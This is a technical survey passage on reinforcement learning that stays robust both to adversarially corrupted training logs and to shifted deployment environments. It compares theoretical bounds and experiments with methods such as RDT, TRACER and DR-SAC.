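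### Best case online, worst case offline

Both theories build a set of kernels around an estimate, any of which might be the true one, but they may use the set in opposite ways. Suppose a learner has recorded 59 successes in 100 tries of the risky action and knows that up to 21 records may be false. Ignoring chance variation, the clean success rate lies between 0.38 and 0.80. An optimistic online learner values the risky action at 0.80 and keeps trying it, while a robust planner values it at 0.38 and picks the safe action.

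Optimism suits an online learner because acting on an overestimate produces the data that corrects it. If the clean rate is 0.8, another 900 genuine tries bring the record to 779 successes in 1,000 and shrink the allowance for false records to 0.021, so the learner knows that risky is better. If the clean rate is 0.38, about 91 more tries push the upper estimate below 0.6, and the learner loses about 20 in total reward. A pessimistic online learner would choose safe, collect no more records of risky and lose 0.2 in every episode if the clean rate is 0.8.

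OPROVI-TV, the online algorithm of Lu and colleagues, assumes the worst case for the deployment shift and the best case for sampling error. Adding a term of order H·C/n to the bonus would keep the upper and lower estimates valid under tampering in an online robust MDP, but a regret bound would also require a new analysis of how corrupted episodes affect exploration.

A learner with a fixed log cannot check an optimistic guess. If the log had no records of an action, an optimistic learner would give that action the highest possible value and choose it. Both theories therefore use the worst case offline. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) formulates offline learning as a max-min problem over plausible kernels. It contrasts this with optimising against a single learned model, whose errors compound when a policy visits poorly covered states and actions.

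*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) studies offline learning when an adversary can corrupt every record. It measures corruption by its total ζ over n episodes of H steps, and its method weights records by how uncertain the learner is about them. In a linear MDP with d features, corruption adds an error of order ζd/n, which matches a known lower bound. For d = 20 and ζ/n = 0.001, the added error is 0.02 before constants. This error is proportional to ζ, whereas the bound of Zhang and colleagues for uneven coverage grows with the square root of the share of false records. The guarantee requires that ζ be known and that the log cover a good policy.

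If the learner's benchmark is the clean optimum, it needs pessimism only to cope with poor data. In an offline robust MDP, it also needs pessimism because the benchmark itself is a worst case. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) therefore treats pessimism and distributional robustness as separate principles. According to the paper, the standard offline penalty no longer applies. Ordinary value depends linearly on each row of the kernel, so an error in the row causes a proportional error in value, whereas robust value depends on the nominal row in a highly non-linear way, which makes sampling error harder to control.

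### Adding the two radii

When the log may contain false records and the deployed environment may differ from the clean one, the two total variation radii add. If the deployed row lies within ρ of the clean row, and the clean row lies within η of the recorded frequencies, then by the triangle inequality the deployed row lies within ρ + η of the recorded frequencies. The worst-case reward over a ball of that radius around the recorded frequencies is a lower bound on the deployed reward.

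The parts of this radius respond differently to more data. The table compares 100 and 10,000 records of risky.

| Reason for doubt | Radius with 100 records | Radius with 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error (95% interval) | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Five false records in total | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 5% of the records false | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Deployment shift | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The sensible benchmark is the policy with the highest robust value around the clean kernel. Suppose η is the same for every pair. Every kernel in the enlarged ball lies within 2η of some kernel that the benchmark policy is also evaluated against. The planner's robust value therefore falls short of the benchmark by at most ηH(H − 1), the same bound as without a deployment shift. The bound does not depend on the radius ρ because the benchmark policy is subject to the same shift.

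Alternatively, the planner can use the recorded frequencies unchanged and allow only for the deployment shift, with a ball of radius ρ. The errors in valuing the benchmark policy and the chosen policy add up to at most ηH(H − 1), the same bound. Suppose ρ = 0.1 and the log shows 72 successes in 100 tries, but up to 8 of the 100 records may be false. The planner with the enlarged ball values the risky action at 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54 and picks the safe action. The planner with the smaller ball values the risky action at 0.72 − 0.1 = 0.62 and picks it.

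The same log could come from a clean rate of 0.80 or 0.64. If the rate is 0.80, risky has a robust value of 0.70, and using the enlarged ball loses 0.10 because it leads to choosing safe. If the rate is 0.64, risky has a robust value of only 0.54, so using the smaller ball loses 0.06 because it leads to choosing risky, and its floor of 0.62 is false. The enlarged ball is the better choice when the floor has to be true.

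### Why supervised learning keeps the two stages apart

The best-developed theory for both threats concerns supervised learning, where a model predicts a label from features rather than making a sequence of decisions. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) let an adversary replace a fraction ε of the training examples and evaluate the model on the worst distribution near the clean one. They measure distance by the Wasserstein-1 metric, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

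Li and colleagues argue against handling both threats with one enlarged set, because errors in the training data arise before the learner chooses a model and shifts in the test distribution arise afterwards. They propose checking that any combined method reduces to standard learning from contaminated data when there is no shift, and to standard distributionally robust optimisation when there is no contamination.

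An earlier formulation that puts outliers inside the uncertainty set fails the first check. As the radius of the shift goes to zero, it approaches a variant of conditional value at risk, which averages the largest losses. Suppose 99 genuine examples have a loss of 1 and a false one has a loss of 1,000. A method that may discard 1% of the examples should drop the false one and get an average of 1. This formulation takes the worst case, so it drops a genuine example instead and gets an average of about 11. Its error bounds also depend on the number of dimensions.

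The method of Li and colleagues applies to linear predictors with a convex Lipschitz loss. The worst-case loss over the Wasserstein ball then equals the ordinary average loss plus a penalty proportional to ρ times the norm of the weights. The penalty does not depend on the data, so contamination affects only the averages, which the algorithm replaces with robust estimates as it updates the weights. With about d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, the error in the worst-case loss is of order √ε, multiplied by the norm of the best weights and the scales of the features and the loss.

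The dual formula for a total variation ball separates the two threats in a similar way. The data enter through the average of the capped next-state values, while the deployment shift enters through the penalty ρ(α − V_min). A planner could therefore estimate the average robustly and leave the penalty unchanged. In a small tabular MDP, the robust estimate would improve little on a plain average, because false outcomes look like real ones. It could help more in linear MDPs, where a few records may strongly influence the fit. A proof would have to bound the error for every cap α and carry it backwards through all H steps.

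### Combined results for MDPs

The closest results for sequential decisions replace the tampering adversary with a milder source of error. In *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Data Sources*, Shi, Xiong and colleagues (2023) learn from logs of several environments that vary randomly around the target and match it on average. In one example, a robot learns to lift a particular bowl from records of larger, smaller, heavier and lighter ones.

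The HetPEVI algorithm subtracts a penalty with two parts, one for the limited number of records and one for the limited number of sources. A lower bound shows that the number of relevant sources must grow like H²/ε², where ε is the target accuracy, even if each source supplies unlimited data. Averaging reduces the error from random variation between sources but not from deliberate tampering. If 25 sources have success rates scattered around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, their mean is typically off by about 0.02. An adversary who could move each rate by 0.1 from 0.8 would lower them all to 0.7, so the mean would be off by 0.1.

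Shi and colleagues extend HetPEVI to a robust MDP with a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius σ around the target. The error still goes to zero as the numbers of sources and records increase, but the main terms of the error bound contain the factor 1/(σP_min), where P_min is the smallest positive transition probability that the best policy meets. With σ = 0.1 and P_min = 0.2, this factor is 50. The bound goes to infinity as σ approaches zero, even though the problem reduces to the one that ordinary HetPEVI solves. By Li and colleagues' first check, this is a weakness of the bound.

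*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) considers both source data whose dynamics differ from the target's and perturbed dynamics at deployment. It applies a single conservative update to the source data and proves one proposition about robustness in training and another about robustness at test time. One parameter controls the tradeoff between the two. Because the source data differ by a shift in dynamics, the result does not cover an adversary who picks which records to falsify.

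*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* combines contaminated records, following Huber's model, with an environment that changes after deployment. The environment changes in response to the learner's policy instead of taking a worst-case form. The goal is a stable policy, one that is optimal in the environment that results from deploying it. If deploying risky lowered its success rate from 0.8 to 0.7, risky would be stable. If the rate fell to 0.5, safe would become better and the learner would switch to it. Risky's rate would then recover, the learner would switch back, and the cycle would repeat. The paper therefore limits how strongly the environment can react and regularises the objective. Repeated retraining then converges to an approximately stable policy, with an error proportional to √ε.

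Searches of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no theorem that combines an adversarially altered dataset with a worst-case set of transition kernels in an MDP. Such a theorem would have to account for how the two threats reinforce each other. States that matter only after a shift are rare in ordinary logs, so an adversary needs few false records to distort the estimates for them. In the hard example for learning from clean episodes, suppose a log includes 30 tries of each action in the bad state, with 27 successes for the better action and 15 for the worse one. Changing 13 of these records can make the counts 20 and 21, which reverses the ranking. A defence designed for clean reward need not protect these records, because the agent never reaches that state in the clean environment.

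## Experiments with corrupted training data and perturbed deployment

The bounds in the previous sections mostly concern small tables of states and actions, or rewards and transitions that are linear in known features. Few of them hold for the neural networks that practical agents use, so only experiments can show whether a method built for one threat helps against the other. Yang and colleagues claimed in 2024 that methods built for test-time robustness fail on corrupted data, but their experiments do not test this claim because they compare only methods built for clean or corrupted data.

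### Disturbance during training and after it

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks. A component called a disruptor alters the agent's observations, its actions or the environment, and users can combine several disruptors. The two main evaluation modes are in-training, where the disruptor acts at every step of both training and testing, and post-training, where it acts only during testing.

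| Training | Testing | Where the combination occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Disturbed | Post-training mode; robust MDPs |
| Disturbed | Disturbed | In-training mode; partly adversarial environments |
| Disturbed | Clean | Corruption-robust learning |

Neither mode matches corruption-robust learning. The in-training mode also does not combine the two threats, because the agent trains under the same kind of disturbance it meets at test time.

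### Learning from corrupted logs

*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared eight methods on nine simulated robot tasks. Three involve running or hopping (MuJoCo), three involve an arm in a kitchen (Kitchen), and three involve a robotic hand (Adroit). The logs were small. Xu and colleagues kept 10% of the MuJoCo trajectories and 1% of the Adroit ones, and the smallest Kitchen log has 3,680 transitions.

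The experiments corrupted the states, actions or rewards in a random 30% of the records. Random corruption added noise of up to one standard deviation to each dimension of a state or action, or replaced a reward with a random number between −30 and 30. Adversarial corruption replaced a state or action with the one, within the same noise limits, that a separately trained agent valued least, and it reversed the sign of rewards.

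Most offline methods learn action values with updates like those of Q-learning, so a corrupted next state distorts the value estimate, and the error spreads to earlier states. Decision Transformer (2021) learns no action values. It predicts the next action in a logged trajectory from the recent states, actions and remaining total rewards.

Robust Decision Transformer (RDT), the method of Xu and colleagues, adds three protections:

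1. It randomly switches off part of the network's internal representation of each input, so that the network does not rely too much on any one feature.
2. It gives less weight to records that it predicts badly. A record with prediction error δ gets weight exp(−βδ²). With β = 1, an error of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.78 and an error of 2 gives a weight of 0.02.
3. Halfway through training, it starts replacing recorded actions or rewards whose prediction errors are extreme outliers with its own predictions. In a test with corrupted actions, 80% to 90% of the records flagged at that point were really false.

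The table gives average scores over all tasks and all three kinds of corrupted element. On this scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Method | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (copies the logged actions) | 31.1 | 25.5 |
| CQL (lowers the values of unfamiliar actions) | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| UWMSG (built for corrupted rewards and transitions) | 3.5 | 4.3 |
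| RIQL (built for corruption of every element) | 29.3 | 30.1 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| RDT | 57.8 | 54.3 |

UWMSG, the neural-network version of Ye and Yang's uncertainty-weighting method, does far worse here than behaviour cloning, which copies the log. This does not contradict their theorem, which requires a log that covers a good policy and allows a larger error when there are few records. On the complete MuJoCo logs with random corruption, UWMSG scored 35.6 and behaviour cloning 26.6.

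RDT's lead was also smaller on the complete logs, where it scored 53.3, compared with 48.9 for Decision Transformer and 47.0 for RIQL. RIQL was ahead when the corruption affected only actions or only rewards. RIQL may also have needed more training. On the hopping task with corrupted actions, it scored 59.6 after 1,000 epochs in Xu and colleagues' experiments and 90.6 after 3,000 epochs in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that 1,000 epochs may be too few for the complete logs.

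Yang and colleagues' own method, TRACER, keeps action values but learns a probability distribution for each one. It uses the logged states, actions and rewards as evidence about that distribution. Corrupted records tend to spread the distribution out, which raises its entropy, so TRACER gives less weight to records whose distributions have high entropy.

Yang and colleagues trained TRACER on complete MuJoCo logs with a 30% corruption rate and tested it only in clean environments. When all elements were corrupted at once, TRACER averaged 24.5 and RIQL 20.3. The gap was much smaller when only one element was corrupted at a time. TRACER then averaged 61.1 and RIQL 60.0 under random corruption, and 58.1 and 56.2 under adversarial corruption.

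Yang and colleagues tested whether entropy identifies false records by comparing the average entropy of 32 false records with that of 32 genuine ones, over many batches. The false records usually had the higher average. This difference is enough to make the weighting useful, but it does not show that TRACER can reliably recognise an individual false record.

### False observations after corrupted training

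Xu and colleagues also tested agents under both disturbances, training them on logs with random corruption in the states, actions and rewards, then giving them false observations to act on. In one test, the false observation was a random point near the true state. In the other, the attacker sampled 50 nearby points and chose the one that most changed the action of a separately trained policy. The perturbation scale ranged from 0 to 0.5.

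Xu and colleagues plot these results without listing scores. RDT stayed stable up to the largest scale, while Decision Transformer and RIQL lost much of their performance. In further tests with only one corrupted element, RDT kept its lead on the Kitchen and Adroit tasks. They left improvements on MuJoCo to future work.

The comparison also included RORL, a 2022 method designed to withstand false observations at test time. RORL failed on these tasks, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the corrupted training data. This result supports the claim of Yang and colleagues, but it comes from only one method, and the small logs may also have contributed to the failure. CQL, which is not designed for either threat, also scored close to zero on most Kitchen and Adroit tasks.

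RDT's stability may come from its protections, or the noisy states in its training data may have taught it to ignore sensor noise. Every agent in these tests trained on corrupted data, so the results cannot separate the two explanations. The stronger attack also targets a different policy from the one under test, and an attacker who optimised against RDT itself might do more damage.

False observations also differ from a changed transition kernel. Suppose the running example has a second state in which risky never succeeds and safe still yields 0.6. The learner plays risky in the first state and safe in the second. If a faulty sensor makes the second state look like the first, the learner plays risky there and earns 0 instead of 0.6, although the kernel has not changed. A robust policy with ρ = 0.1 makes the same choices and has the same loss. Conversely, if risky's success rate in the first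 state falls to 0.5, every observation is still correct, and a policy robust only to sensor noise keeps playing risky.

Xu and colleagues' experiment shows that one method can tolerate corrupted logs and noisy sensors together, but it does not show that the method can tolerate changes in friction or mass. Two later studies, from 2025 and 2026, tested such changes, but with agents trained on clean data.

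### Changed physics after clean training

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, adapted soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous actions, to a robust MDP. Their uncertainty set is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball of radius δ, for which

worst-case average = max over β ≥ 0 of { −β log(average of exp(−V/β)) − βδ },

where V is the value of the next state and the average is under the nominal kernel. Because the average is inside a logarithm, a single observed next state gives a biased estimate. Cui and colleagues therefore train a generative model on the log and draw several next states from it for each record. A second network predicts a good β for every state and action, so the algorithm does not have to solve a separate optimisation problem for each one.

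The agents trained on a million clean records per task, and Cui and colleagues then changed the physics or added noise:

| Change at deployment | DR-SAC | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum length changed by 20% | 35% more reward than SAC | – |
| Lunar lander engine power changed by 20% | About 240 | All others below 180 |
| HalfCheetah joint damping varied within 50% | Above 6,300 | SAC fell below 5,950 |

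Cui and colleagues also report a reward 9.8 times SAC's when the lander's engine power falls by 30%. Lander rewards can be negative, so this ratio depends heavily on how close SAC's reward was to zero.

Another robust method, RFQI, did well on some tasks but needed up to 23 times as much training time. On two tasks, Cui and colleagues gave RFQI and DR-SAC the same numerical radius, although RFQI defines its uncertainty set by total variation and DR-SAC by KL. The same radius can allow different amounts of perturbation under the two measures. In the running example, a radius of 0.75 lowers the chance of the good state from 0.8 to about 0.23 under KL and to 0.05 under total variation, while a radius of 0.25 lowers it to 0.48 under KL and 0.55 under total variation.

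The KL set also fits these tasks poorly. The simulated pendulum is deterministic, and a KL ball cannot add new next states, so it contains only the original transition. A longer pendulum moves to a different state, so its kernel lies outside the ball. DR-SAC is still cautious because its generative model produces a spread of next states, but the robust guarantee for the true kernel does not cover the change in length. The convergence theorem also assumes a finite number of actions, while the experiments use continuous actions.

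Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add robustness after training, without changing any network. Their agent first learns a policy, a value function and several models of the environment from clean interaction. At deployment, it repeats these steps before every action:

1. It simulates possible action sequences with the learned models.
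2. After each simulated step, it moves the predicted next state a limited distance in the direction that most lowers its estimated value.
3. It stops a simulation when the models disagree too much about the next state.
4. It takes the first action of the plan with the best results and starts again.

This adversary moves the next state itself, so it can reach states that a KL ball would exclude. Herremans and colleagues tested the method on a hopping robot with changed torso mass and friction, and on a robot arm with changed damping and gear ratio. They trained with five random seeds and averaged 20 test episodes per seed. The curves show smaller losses than the original policy's in every test, including those that changed two parameters at once.

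Further tests examined the parts of the method separately. On the arm, planning without the adversary improved robustness considerably, but on other tasks the whole gain often came from the adversary. Without the check on model disagreement, the method did worse on the arm than the original policy. For the hopping robot, distance limits between 0.045 and 0.075 worked about equally well, and 0.12 was too large.

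The method also needs much more computation per action. Each decision for the hopping robot took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds, depending on the graphics card, while the simulator advances 0.008 seconds per decision. Herremans and colleagues measured these times with 20-step simulations, but they list 40 steps for the experiments.

They acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee. Its adversary moves the agent toward next states with low ordinary value, whereas the robust Bellman equation uses the robust value. Suppose one next state is worth 0.5 under every kernel, and another is worth 0.6 normally but 0.3 in the worst case. The adversary moves the agent to the first state, so the planner's estimate is 0.5 although the worst-case value is 0.3.

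### Attacks and settings in the experiments

These experiments corrupt 30% of the records. At that rate, Zhang and colleagues' lower bound rules out a useful worst-case guarantee for problems with about four or more features. But the experimental attacker corrupts randomly chosen records and keeps its changes to states and actions within fixed limits, so it cannot concentrate on one important action as the attacker in the theorems can. A high score against it therefore does not show that an algorithm would withstand the stronger attacker.

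The experiments also rely on information that a real user may lack. Xu and colleagues choose RDT's settings separately for each group of tasks and each corrupted element, and RDT corrects actions only when they are corrupted. Cui and colleagues try several values of δ and keep the most robust overall. Herremans and colleagues enlarge their distance limit until robustness stops improving. These results show what the methods can achieve with well-chosen settings, but they don't show how to choose a radius before the change in the environment is known.

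Neither DR-SAC nor the method of Herremans and colleagues was tested on corrupted data, and both depend on a learned model of the environment. A generative model trained on the earlier log, in which an adversary turned 21 of risky's successes into failures, would produce good outcomes about 59% of the time, and worst-case planning would only lower this figure. Checking whether several models disagree would do little to reveal the false records, because models trained on resampled versions of the same log would all estimate a success rate near 0.59.
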